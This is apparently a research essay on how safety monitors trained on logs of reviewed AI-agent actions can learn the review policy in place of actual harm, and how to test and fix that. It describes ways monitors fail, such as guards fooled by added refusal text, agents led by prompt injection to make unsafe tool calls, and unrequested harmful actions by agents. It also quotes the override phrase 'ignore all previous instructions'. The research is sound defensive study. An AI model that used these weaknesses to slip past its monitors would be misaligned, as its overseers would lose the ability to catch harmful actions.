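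A monitor's own earlier verdicts can still mislead it if they appear in its input. In the training logs, an early approval may have come from a user who knew that a backup existed. If the monitor replaces the user, its own approvals appear in the same place in the transcript, and it may treat them as evidence that a backup exists, even though nobody has checked. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a language model guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper. The guess becomes part of the model's input, and the model continues as if the name were known to be correct.

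The two calculations agree when the inputs reveal what the actor knew. If the monitor could see a listing of the folder, the agent's decision to delete it would add little information. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to be small in many practical settings.

Otherwise, calculating the effect of setting an action requires knowing what causes what. If someone placed the prize only after the choice, and always in the chosen box, opening box 1 at random would win every time. But the records of the expert's choices would look the same whether the prize was placed before or after the choice. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem remains even with a dataset that contains every possible sequence of actions and results. They can train a model correctly if an expert who knows θ can say what they would do in each situation the model reaches, but a stored log doesn't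 include the expert's answers for new situations.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusion, because those actions no longer depend on anything hidden from the model. The equivalent for a monitor would be training it on outcomes of the new agent's actions. The agent has to act, at least in a sandbox, before anyone can record those outcomes.

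They also describe how an action can look worse than it is. In a three-round card game, one opening always wins if the player follows it with two particular moves, and otherwise loses. The other opening wins half the time regardless of later moves. Among players who choose at random, the first opening wins only a quarter of its games, so a model trained on those games favours the second, although the first is better for a competent player. Similarly, a database migration could look dangerous in a log because earlier agents seldom finished one properly. A monitor trained on that log would overestimate the risk from an agent that finishes migrations properly.

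### Alternative actions from the same starting point

A similar problem has been measured in robotics. Robots can choose between possible movements using world models, which predict an action's results. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) warns that giving such a model a candidate action doesn't by itself establish how the world would respond to an action nobody chose. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of these models, an attempt to lift a milk carton failed, but the model generated a video of a successful lift. The model had been trained mostly on successful attempts.

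Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to correct world models' tendency to predict success for robot actions that fail. They altered the robot's movements partway through successful demonstrations, for example by making it release an object too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. They then trained existing world models further on the results. On 484 failures held out from this training, a model given only additional standard data predicted success 80% of the time, while four models trained with the altered actions did so between 30% and 43% of the time.

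For one of these models, the AUROC for separating successes from failures rose from 0.50 to 0.74, but the model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful actions, up from 31%. The improvement was smaller on three groups of tasks for which the model had seen no altered actions, with AUROCs of 0.63, 0.59 and 0.49.

Xu and colleagues also compared equal numbers of failures from two sources. After training on altered demonstrations, the average predicted value was 0.124 higher for successful actions than for failing ones. After training on failures from the robot's own new attempts, the difference was only 0.014. Additional failures therefore helped much less than examples of different actions tried from the same starting point.

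The original models may have been too optimistic simply because they had seen few failures, so these figures don't measure how much an agent's hidden knowledge distorts a log. They still suggest that a developer who labels actions in a sandbox should also run commands the agent didn't choose.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would handle reviewers' decisions and imposed actions differently from an ordinary monitor. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and is meant to have no goals of its own. The paper gives requirements and mathematical arguments but doesn't describe a trained system.

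The predictor's training data would treat direct measurements, the output of executed code and mathematical proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explains that the instruction "ignore all previous instructions" would enter the system only as the fact that someone wrote those words. The truth of a claim is a separate, unobserved variable, which the predictor must consider as a possible explanation for why somebody made the claim.

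Bengio and colleagues don't discuss review logs, but a denial fits this scheme well. The developer would record that a particular reviewer denied a particular command and leave unknown whether the command would have done harm, without having to enter a 1 or a 0. How the denial changed the estimate of harm would depend on how reviewers behave.

Suppose that 10% of commands of some kind are harmful, and that reviewers deny 13.6% of the harmful ones, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and 3% of the harmless ones. After a denial, the probability that the command is harmful is

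(0.10 × 0.136) / (0.10 × 0.136 + 0.90 × 0.03) ≈ 33%.

After an approval, the probability that a command is harmful is 9%, barely lower than before, because these reviewers approve almost everything. If a stricter reviewer denied 90% of harmful commands and 1% of harmless ones, a denial would raise the probability to 91% and an approval would lower it to about 1%. Each record also includes its source and time, so the predictor could in principle learn to give less weight to approvals late in a long session. It would still need the rate at which each reviewer denies harmful commands, and an ordinary log can't supply that rate without outcomes for denied commands.

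The predictor must also answer questions about events set from outside, an intervention written with "do". Setting an event this way may change the probabilities the predictor assigns to future events but not to past ones. In the folder example, imposing a deletion would leave the probability that the folder is irreplaceable at 50%. The formal requirement covers only the release of the predictor's own answers, which can influence the people who read them. Bengio and colleagues also intend the predictor to evaluate other candidate actions, and the same notation applies to an agent's commands.

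As a guardrail, the predictor compares the risk of going ahead with the risk of holding back. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. For an agent's action a in context c, with H as the harmful event, the comparison would be

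excess = logit P(H | c, do(run a)) − logit P(H | c, do(block a)),

where logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The guardrail blocks the action if the excess reaches a threshold α.

Suppose an AI proposes deleting a folder, and the predicted chance of harm is 1% if the guardrail blocks the deletion. If the predictor treats the deletion as set from outside, it predicts a 50% chance of harm from running it, an excess of 4.6. If it treats the proposal as evidence that the folder is disposable, it predicts 2.2%, an excess of 0.8. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the deletion in the first case and allow it in the second.

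Measuring risk in log-odds can also give a small increase in the probability of harm a higher score than a large one. An action that raises the chance of harm from 0.001% to 0.01% has an excess of 2.3, while one that raises it from 50% to 70% has an excess of 0.85. A threshold of 1 would block the first and allow the second, although the second adds far more expected harm. This rule may suit catastrophes, where even a tiny increase matters, but it is strange for everyday file operations.

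Bengio and colleagues also note that the comparison assumes holding back is the safe default, which isn't true if the action is an urgent security update. They add that many actions that each stay below the threshold could add up to a serious risk, so the whole deployment needs a separate limit.

### Consequence-invariant training

Consequence-invariant training, like the counterfactual oracle, is meant to stop a predictor from making its own predictions come true. Bengio and colleagues require that the training objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep never favour a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers.

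The predictor may still learn to forecast those effects, and developers may include observed effects as ordinary records in the data for a later training run. In the formal version, if two futures are equally likely beforehand, training can't favour a predictor that pushes events towards one over a predictor that pushes equally hard towards the other.

This would rule out some practices that sound sensible. For example, a company couldn't release several versions of a monitor and keep the one followed by the fewest recorded incidents, because this would also favor a monitor whose reassuring scores stopped people from looking for harm.

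Bengio and colleagues use the requirement to support a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, which they define as one that would cause too much additional harm despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C·R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and the argument for a small C is that nothing in training rewards those errors. Neither number can be calculated in practice.

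The agent's choices can also cause confounding, which is a different problem. Researchers call it policy confounding when it affects what an agent learns from its own behaviour. *Bad Habits* (2023) shows that agents that repeatedly follow the same paths can pick up habits that fail elsewhere. *Breaking Habits* (2025) explains that an agent's policy influences both earlier and later observations, which creates correlations that hold only where the agent usually goes.

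The folder log contains such a correlation even though no predictor influenced anything in it. Consequence-invariance removes a reason to distort the predictions but doesn't correct the data, so a training process that ignores all consequences of deployment could still use this fixed log to produce a monitor that classifies deletions as safe.

The limit on dangerous predictors doesn't cover this error either. It measures danger against the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data and the prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data). If the posterior implies that deletions are safe, a predictor that agrees with it counts as correct. One false belief lowers the score of every deletion, so the error requires no improbable coordination. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that whether the data are sufficient to recognise the relevant hazards "is a separate, credible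 question not settled by our theorems".

### Causal knowledge from observation

Critics of Scientist AI object that observation alone can't reveal what causes what. A learner also needs either assumptions or the ability to act and see what happens, but its predictor is supposed to learn from a fixed dataset without acting.

The folder log shows why this objection is serious. Two explanations predict exactly the same pattern of deletions and harm. In the "informed" explanation, the agent looks inside each folder and mostly deletes disposable ones. In the "uninformed" explanation, it deletes 46% of folders regardless of their contents, and any deletion has a 2.2% chance of doing harm. If someone imposed a deletion, however, the chance of harm would be 50% under the first explanation and 2.2% under the second.

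Bengio accepts the general point, writing in a 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, that several causal models can remain compatible with even infinite observational data. The disagreement is therefore about whether the available assumptions are good enough.

One such assumption is that causes come before their effects. Bengio and colleagues restrict the predictor to causal models that respect the order of events. If the records have timestamps, this settles some cases, including the version of the box game in which someone places the prize after the choice. It doesn't help with the folders, because under both explanations their contents were fixed before the agent acted.

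Human writing is another source of causal knowledge. People describe what commands do in manuals and what went wrong in incident reports, and many of them had run experiments. A predictor trained on such text doesn't need a log to learn that deleting the only copy of a file destroys it. It may also have learned that careful agents inspect folders first, which favours the informed explanation. Critics reply that a system relying on this knowledge can only collect what people already know about causes. That matters less for a guardrail than for a scientist, since the effects of most commands are well known. But the predictor can't learn what a particular folder contains from general knowledge, and people can mistake correlations for causes when they write.

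Bengio's main answer is to keep several competing explanations of the data and use a Bayesian predictor to give each a probability. Ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation that fits, and nothing in the objective requires it to consider others. If the two explanations of the folder log are equally probable, the average predicted harm from an imposed deletion is 26%, which is high enough to justify caution. For major harms, the blog post proposes an even stricter rule of rejecting an action if any plausible explanation predicts such a harm.

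In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this idea to derive upper bounds on the true probability of harm. For the first bound, the guardrail finds the explanation with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. With enough data, its predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. This result assumes that the prior gives the true explanation some probability, that the records are independent samples from an unchanging source, and that no two explanations predict the same data.

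The folder example violates the last assumption, so more records never change the relative probability of the two explanations. Suppose the prior gives the informed explanation 1% and the uninformed one 99%. Multiplying each prior by the probability of harm that the explanation predicts gives 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and 0.99 × 0.022 ≈ 0.022. The guardrail therefore selects the uninformed explanation and predicts 2.2% harm, even if the informed one is true.

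A second bound drops the assumptions about independence and distinct explanations. The guardrail ranks explanations by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. (This α is separate from the threshold for excess harm.) Its estimate is the highest probability of harm predicted by any explanation it keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true explanation, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

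With a prior of 1% for the informed explanation and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.0005. The guardrail then keeps both explanations and predicts 50% harm, which is correct if the informed one is true. But a developer doesn't know the prior probability of the true explanation and has to guess a value low enough to be safe. With a very small α, the guardrail also keeps far-fetched explanations that make ordinary actions look dangerous.

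Bengio, Cohen and colleagues observed this tradeoff in a simulation where an agent chose repeatedly between ten options and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, but few when α was close to 1, and explosions were then common. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio's blog post summarizing the work, describes this as a toy setting in which the probabilities can be calculated exactly. A real guardrail would have to approximate them with a neural network, and Bengio considers missing explanations the most serious danger. If the network gives the correct explanation almost no probability, sampling from it is unlikely to reveal the omission.

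The paper on Bayesian oracles also considers a case where one explanation predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. If harm goes unrecorded, the second explanation becomes more probable because it predicts the records better. A Bayesian monitor trained on a log with many unnoticed harms would therefore move towards predicting recorded harm. A small enough α would probably keep both explanations under consideration until the first recording failure, but the bound doesn't guarantee this afterwards.

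The objection is weaker if the dataset includes experiments. Consequence-invariance allows the predictor to learn from actions that other people or systems took, so it doesn't have to act itself. A developer could restore a few folder sessions in a sandbox, choose folders at random and delete them. Each harmful deletion is 23 times as likely under the informed explanation as under the uninformed one (50% against 2.2%). If the first two deletions both destroyed somebody's only copy, the probability of the informed explanation would rise from 1% to 84%, a change that no number of additional records from the original agent could produce.

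## Testing whether a monitor has learned harm or the review policy

Developers usually test a classifier on records set aside before training. With a review log, this test can favor the wrong monitor, because the same reviewers produced both the training records and the test records. In the version of the invented log where reviewers stopped 99% of risky actions, a monitor that ranks routine actions above risky ones has an AUROC of 0.53 on recorded outcomes, while a monitor with the correct ranking has 0.47. A developer who relied on this test would choose the first monitor, although its AUROC for harm if the action is run is 0.12.

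A held-out test checks only how well a model predicts risk as that model defines it. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* gives four estimates for a 75-year-old man in hospital with Covid-19 and two other conditions. His 28-day risk was 46% if intensive care counted as a bad outcome, 40% if the model ignored intensive care, and 33% if only deaths outside intensive care counted. A model of any of these three risks could pass a held-out test. The fourth estimate, his risk of death if nobody received intensive care, was 39%. If intensive care saves lives, that estimate should have been above 40%, and the researchers blame missing data such as oxygen levels. Developers can check a monitor the same way. Unless interventions cause harm, the estimate of the harm an action would cause if it ran without intervention should not be lower than recorded harm.

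The number of actions a monitor blocks is even less informative. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that blocks an agent's tool call if it can't find an acceptable way to reverse the effects. It blocked 1,745 calls by six agents, including many returns and exchanges that customers may have wanted. According to the paper, this log "cannot establish false-veto rates or prevented harm". Task scores didn't show whether the blocks were justified either. On airline tasks, the full system raised one agent's average score by 0.080, and a version that refused nearly every call that would change anything raised it by 0.087.

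### Accuracy after deployment

Once a monitor is in use, it becomes part of the review policy, so its blocks affect the outcomes that developers use to judge it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem for medical models in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it to choose treatments. Such a model can also be harmful, which they define as some group of patients doing worse than under the old policy.

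Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and reserves treatment for patients with the best prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

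Suppose, for example, that 70% of patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 50% of patients with fast tumours survive with it and 30% without. If the groups are equally large, the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 when patients with fast tumours stop getting radiotherapy, because the patients it expected to do badly now do worse.

A monitor's scores could similarly look more accurate if blocking causes harm. Suppose 5% of security updates cause harm when they run, but 15% of blocked updates lead to harm because attackers exploit the unpatched software. A monitor that gives these updates high scores and blocks them would increase the harm among its high-scoring actions. If updates are a tenth of all actions and 1% of the rest do harm, its AUROC rises from 0.63 to 0.77.

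Blocking usually prevents harm, which makes a useful monitor look worse on recorded outcomes. Suppose nobody reviews the 10,000 actions in the invented log, and 490 do harm. If a monitor then blocks every risky action, harm falls to 90 cases, all among the routine actions that the monitor scored as safer, so its AUROC on recorded outcomes falls from 0.88 to 0.45. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that someone who relied on the AUROC might withdraw a model that was helping.

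Harm can also rise while the AUROC falls, so a falling AUROC is not reassuring in itself. Suppose instead that reviewers had been checking every action and preventing half of the harm, and that the company then uses the monitor to send them only the risky actions. Routine actions now run unchecked, so harm rises from 245 cases to 290, while the AUROC falls from 0.87 to 0.80. A developer has to know the previous review policy to interpret the change.

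Calibration gives a more surprising result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old data and still calibrated after deployment, using it changed nothing that mattered. Write π₀(x) and π₁(x) for the probability of intervening on a kind of action x before and after deployment. The change in recorded harm is

(π₁(x) − π₀(x)) · (P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x)).

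If the scores matched recorded harm both before and after the monitor started blocking actions, then the change in the intervention rate times the effect of intervening on harm is zero. Either reviewers intervene as often as before, or intervening makes no difference to harm. For example, if a monitor gives risky actions a 40% chance of harm, and 40% of them still do harm after it starts blocking, the blocking isn't preventing any harm.

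The proof covers a simple case, with two kinds of patient and an old policy that treated everyone or no one. With more kinds of action, harm could rise for some actions and fall for others with the same score, so that the changes cancel out.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated the effect with a published hospital model. They simulated doctors who treated some of the patients it flagged and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model's AUROC dropped sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though its predictions stayed the same. They also derived a correction that adds to the model's precision the harm it prevented divided by the share of cases it flagged.

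In the first version of the invented log, suppose that the monitor flagged all the risky actions and that its alerts caused all the interventions on them. Its recorded precision is 8%. The monitor flagged 1,000 of the 10,000 actions, and the interventions prevented 320 harms, so the corrected precision is 8% + 32% = 40%. This correction requires an estimate of how much harm interventions prevent, and a hidden confounder would distort that estimate too.

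Another option is silent deployment, in which the model scores cases but nobody sees the scores. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes it as a way to check a model locally before it influences care. If other reviewers keep working, the test still measures the model's agreement with recorded harm, as with the counterfactual oracle's hidden answers.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test of whether a model helps patients is to give it to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. A company could likewise give a monitor to randomly chosen teams of developers and compare their outcomes with those of other teams. This would show whether the monitor reduces harm, but not whether it has learned to recognize harm, because a monitor that only imitates careful reviewers could also reduce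 it.

### Retraining on the monitor's own blocks

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their theory, the data depend on the model in use. Developers often respond to changing data by repeatedly retraining on the latest records and deploying the new model. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller average error when each is measured on the data it would produce.

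A stable monitor can be stably wrong about harm if run. Suppose a monitor replaces all the reviewers and blocks each action with a probability of twice its score p, and that the log records blocked actions as harmless. For actions with a 40% chance of harm if run, retraining gives a new score of

0.4 · (1 − 2p).

If the first score is the correct 0.40, the monitor blocks 80% of these actions and recorded harm is 8%. The retrained monitor therefore scores them 0.08 and blocks only 16%, which raises the next score to about 0.34. The swings shrink until the score settles at 0.22. The monitor then blocks 44% of the actions and recorded harm is 22%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Under squared error, the performatively optimal score is 0.31. It is higher than the stable score because extra blocks make outcomes easier to predict, but it is still below the 0.40 probability of harm if the actions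 run.

Repeated retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the penalty has a suitable shape. If the monitor in the example blocked with a probability of 2.5 times its score, the score would alternate between 0.40 and 0 forever, much like the threshold monitor described earlier.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about medical risk scores. Under certain conditions, a score that is repeatedly refitted comes to estimate patients' risk after doctors have acted on it.

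The swings can be informative. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes that equal a part the model doesn't affect, called the stable signal, plus the model's prediction times a feedback strength. In the example the stable signal is 0.4, which is harm if run, and the feedback strength is −0.8. Hardt proves that two rounds of retraining are enough to recover both. The scores were 0.40, 0.08 and 0.336, so the feedback strength is

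(0.336 − 0.08) / (0.08 − 0.40) = −0.8,

and the stable signal is 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.40.

A developer could therefore use a monitor's own failures to learn an action's harm if run, but harm would occur while the monitor's scores were too low. The calculation assumes that feedback is linear and that agents propose the same mix of actions in every round. If human reviewers work alongside the monitor, the stable signal is the rate of harm with those reviewers in place.

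Leaving blocked actions out of the training data causes a different problem, because retraining can then move the model as far as possible from the right answer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) imagines a lender with two types of applicant, all of whom would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, and any value above zero rejects the type that makes up 90% of applicants. Everyone the model accepts repays, so retraining pushes the number to its maximum, even though no applicant has changed their behaviour. With data on all applicants, retraining would set the number to zero, which is the right answer.

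A monitor that wrongly blocks a harmless command would never collect the evidence that could show the command is harmless. Retraining therefore tends to correct a monitor that is too permissive about some kind of action, but not one that is too strict. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in payment fraud detection.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming a range for each rejected case's outcome probability and training against the worst case within it. They prove that one round of this retraining produces a model within a bounded distance of the one full data would have produced, and that the bound shrinks as the lender rejects fewer cases or narrows the ranges. In a lending simulation, the method did almost as well as retraining with every outcome known.

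### Manual approval and auto mode

Anthropic has published a comparison of two review policies in real use, manual approval and auto mode. It used Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model gave the severity grades described earlier and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action. Serious harm (severity 7 or more) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. The rate was higher under manual approval at every severity level tested.

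These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the pipeline flags each mode. Suppose it flags 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, and 63 flagged sessions in each mode contain serious harm. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally dangerous. This could happen if the classifier's denials make the pipeline more likely to flag a session. If the pipeline instead flags auto mode less often than manual mode, auto mode's real advantage is larger than it appears. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates or the number of sessions, and neither figure includes harm that the pipeline missed.

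Opting in mainly affects which accounts the results describe, because accounts that share their data may differ from those that don't, for example in how sensitive their code is. It would bias the comparison between modes only if the relationship between opting in and harm differed between modes.

The choice of mode is a more serious problem, because auto mode did not become the default until August 2026. Developers who work on live systems may have kept manual approval because a mistake would be costly. Their sessions would then contain more opportunities for production-level harm, whichever mode they used. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if people who chose auto mode were less careful or ran longer sessions, where more could go wrong.

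The grading may add another bias. If the transcripts showed denials, the grading model could use them to identify which sessions were in auto mode, and it might treat a denial as a sign that the session was safe. It might also misclassify a user's reflexive approval as an explicit request, which would make manual approval look better than it was.

Random assignment would keep users' own choice of settings from biasing the comparison. When Anthropic changes a default, it could first apply the change to a random half of accounts and compare the two halves, counting users who switch back in the half they were assigned to. Graders should see a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not, without knowing which half each session came from.

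If serious unrequested harm occurred in 0.1% of manual sessions and 0.04% of auto-mode sessions, such a sample would need about 30,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewers could grade far fewer sessions by grading every flagged one and a small random share of the others, then weighting the results to correct for the sampling.

Even a perfect trial would only compare the harm recorded under two review policies. It could show that auto mode is the safer policy, which is what Anthropic wanted to know, but not how closely the classifier's judgements match the harm that actions would cause if run.

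### Tests that can tell

A better test changes something that affects reviewers' decisions but not harm, or the reverse. The table shows the results to expect from a monitor that has learned to predict one of three things: the harm an action would cause if it ran, whether reviewers would deny it, or the recorded harm, with blocked actions counted as harmless.

| Test | Learned harm if run | Learned denials | Learned recorded harm |
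|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything after the first sign of review | Accuracy mostly holds | Accuracy falls if the monitor relied on traces | Accuracy falls if the monitor relied on traces |
| Swap an earlier approval for a denial that doesn't change the action's effect | Score stays the same | Score probably rises | Score probably falls |
| Retrain on stricter reviewers' decisions about the same actions | Score stays the same | Score rises | Score falls |
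| Compare look-alike actions with different effects | Harmful one scores higher | Harmful one scores higher only if reviewers noticed the difference | Harmful one may score lower if reviewers caught it |
| Plant harmful actions that reviewers usually catch | High score | High score | Low score |
| Plant harmful actions that reviewers usually miss | High score | Low score | High score |

The last two rows are most useful together because only a monitor that has learned how harmful an action would be if run gives high scores to both kinds of action.

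To remove signs of review, a developer cuts each session off before the first denial, warning or change in the user's instructions that could reveal a review, much as the sepsis evaluation did. Other fields can leak information too, and Feng and colleagues removed timestamps and similar metadata from the logs that trained *HazardAuditor*. Cutting also removes useful context, so the developer should cut similar amounts from sessions without denials and measure how much accuracy falls.

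Comparing actions only with others that have the same review history also helps. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, did something similar for prompt injections. The agent made an unsafe tool call in 141 of 240 attacked sessions, and another 40 sessions contained no attack. Sinha trained a simple monitor on the model's internal activity to separate unsafe sessions from all the others. The monitor perfectly distinguished attacked but safe sessions from clean ones (AUROC 1.00), but it reached only 0.67 when predicting, before the action appeared, which attacked sessions would turn unsafe.

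The monitor had mostly learned to recognise attacks. When Sinha trained the same type of monitor only on attacked sessions, its AUROC for predicting the unsafe action rose to 0.76, and a stronger type reached 0.85. An ordinary text classifier did equally well, so the gain came from the choice of training examples, not access to the model's internals. The pattern also varied between models. On one of the other two Sinha tested, the monitor trained on the mixed examples ranked attacked but safe sessions below clean ones. The equivalent test for a review log is to calculate the AUROC separately for actions with and without an earlier denial.

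Adding refusals to chatbot responses has already shown that some language-model guards, which classify responses as harmful or harmless, use refusal wording as a shortcut. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined a popular training set and found that every refusal of a harmful request was labeled "unharmful". They then added a short refusal to harmful responses and left the rest of the text unchanged. The most affected guard in their main test changed its verdict to harmless for 38% of the harmful responses with at least one of three refusals. Adding unrelated sentences changed the verdict for less than 1%.

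The shortcut appeared in guards from several developers, and smaller versions of a guard were generally more vulnerable than larger ones. Two guards trained on a wider variety of safe responses were barely affected. These guards evaluate text, and no one had intervened to change the outcomes in their training data. But training a monitor on logs in which denials precede harmless outcomes similarly rewards it for treating a denial as a sign of safety.

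The swap has to leave the action's effect unchanged. If an agent is trying to get around a denial, a higher score may be justified. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by restoring the same workspace before each run, changing only the record of an earlier, unrelated decision, and running the same command. Adding a neutral message of the same length to other copies shows how much the score changes in response to irrelevant text.

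Testing with different reviewers requires putting the same actions through several review policies. Yan's simulated day is a useful template because all three groups supervised the same actions. Yan also presented them in two orders, so that the excessive ones didn't all come late in the day, when people might be tired.

Look-alike pairs test whether a monitor responds to an action's effect or to something that usually accompanies it. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail score that compares the influence of the user's request with that of outside text. In one of their 24 cases, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The transfer is the same whether the account number comes from the user or from a legitimate banking tool. In all 24 cases, the action scored as more like an attack when the information came from the tool. Changing the recipient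 to someone the user had not chosen also made the action score as more like an attack, but by less on average.

A set of pairs should therefore include some that differ in effect and some with only harmless differences, which should not change the score. For differences in effect, *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) provides 24 scenarios in which new information about the system reverses which action is safe. The matched "make clean" workspaces described earlier would serve the same purpose. The paper also includes six obviously destructive actions to check that a guardrail flags anything at all.

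Ahad and colleagues' results also support testing the whole path from proposal to decision. In one guardrail, 57.5% of unauthorised actions passed an automatic check and never reached the stricter review, compared with 29.2% of authorised ones. Testing only the actions that reached the stricter review would have left out those that skipped it.

Planted actions give the developer outcomes that don't depend on any reviewer. *OSGuard* (2026) describes desktop tasks that keep their original instructions but run in a modified environment, where an unsafe step looks reasonable and a safe route still exists. Automatic checks examine the system's state for damage. To test a monitor on such tasks, the developer would have it score each action before running that action in the sandbox. Planted actions don't represent the mix of actions in real use, so they are better for comparing monitors than for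 estimating how often one will fail in practice.

### A direct experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied these tests to a monitor trained on a log of reviewed AI actions. Wu and colleagues came closest with their permission predictor, but they measured its agreement with users' answers rather than with harm. The parts needed for a direct experiment already exist.

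The experiment would start with about 50,000 proposed actions in a sandbox with files, databases and a simulated mailbox. Some should come from several agents, and others should be commands that no agent chose, so that an agent's hidden knowledge doesn't make dangerous actions look safe. The researchers would determine each action's outcome from snapshots and repeated continuations, as described earlier, and keep 10,000 actions for testing. These must include harmful actions that the reviewers usually miss and harmless ones that they usually block. Otherwise, the test couldn't show whether the monitor had learned to predict harm or blocking.

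Simple programs would act as reviewers, so the researchers would know the exact probability that each action is blocked. All the programs would review the same 40,000 training actions, so their logs would differ only in the effects of review. The share of risky actions blocked would range from 10% to 99% across programs. Some programs would have access to facts that the log omits, such as whether a backup exists. Others would simulate declining attention during a session, or become stricter after the agent makes a mistake, since Wu and colleagues found that people then grant fewer permissions. One program would block at random, which should leave the ranking of actions unchanged.

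The researchers would train a separate monitor for each combination of log and label type. The table shows the score each monitor should approach for a kind of action that does harm 40% of the time if run, assuming that blocks always prevent harm. "Informed" reviewers know which of these actions would do harm and block only those, while "uninformed" reviewers can't tell which ones would.

| Label | Uninformed, block 10% | Uninformed, block 90% | Informed, block 10% of harmful | Informed, block 90% of harmful |
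|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's decision | 10% | 90% | 4% | 36% |
| Recorded outcome, blocked actions count as harmless | 36% | 4% | 36% | 4% |
| Outcome of allowed actions only | 40% | 40% | 38% | 6% |
| Sandbox outcome for every action | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

No label from an ordinary log is correct in every column. When reviewers are strict and informed, their decisions come closest to the truth, because they block almost exactly the harmful actions. When reviewers are uninformed, the outcomes of allowed actions are correct, but the reviewers' decisions are badly wrong. A developer therefore has to know something about the reviewers before choosing a label.

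The formulas already predict these scores for a flexible model with unlimited data. The experiment would show how close real monitors come to those scores when they have limited data, must generalise from similar commands and start with some knowledge of software.

The researchers should decide in advance how to interpret a change in the monitor's score. When the labels are recorded outcomes, replacing lenient reviewers with strict ones should lower the score by 32 points if the monitor learns the policy completely. A drop of 16 points or more could count as learning the review policy. A drop of less than 3 points could count as learning harm, provided that the monitor ranks the test actions about as well as one trained on sandbox outcomes. A drop in between would mean that the monitor learned some of both. When the labels are reviewers' decisions, the equivalent test is whether the score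 rises when the same actions go to stricter reviewers.

To test whether prior knowledge protects a monitor, the researchers would compare a small network trained from scratch with pretrained language models of at least two sizes. They would also test the language models with written criteria and no training on the log. Half of the actions would use familiar commands, and the rest would use invented tools whose names don't reveal what they do. A language model can know from pretraining that a familiar command deletes files, but it can learn what the invented tools do only from the log.

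If a language model trained on the strict reviewers' outcomes keeps its scores near 40% for familiar dangerous commands, while its scores for equally dangerous invented tools fall towards 4%, then prior knowledge is protecting it on the familiar commands. If both scores fall, prior knowledge isn't enough. Training on logs of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 40,000 actions would show whether the protection weakens as the log grows. Pretrained guards are vulnerable to added refusals, which suggests that the protection may be incomplete, so each log should also have two versions, one with earlier denials visible and one without them.

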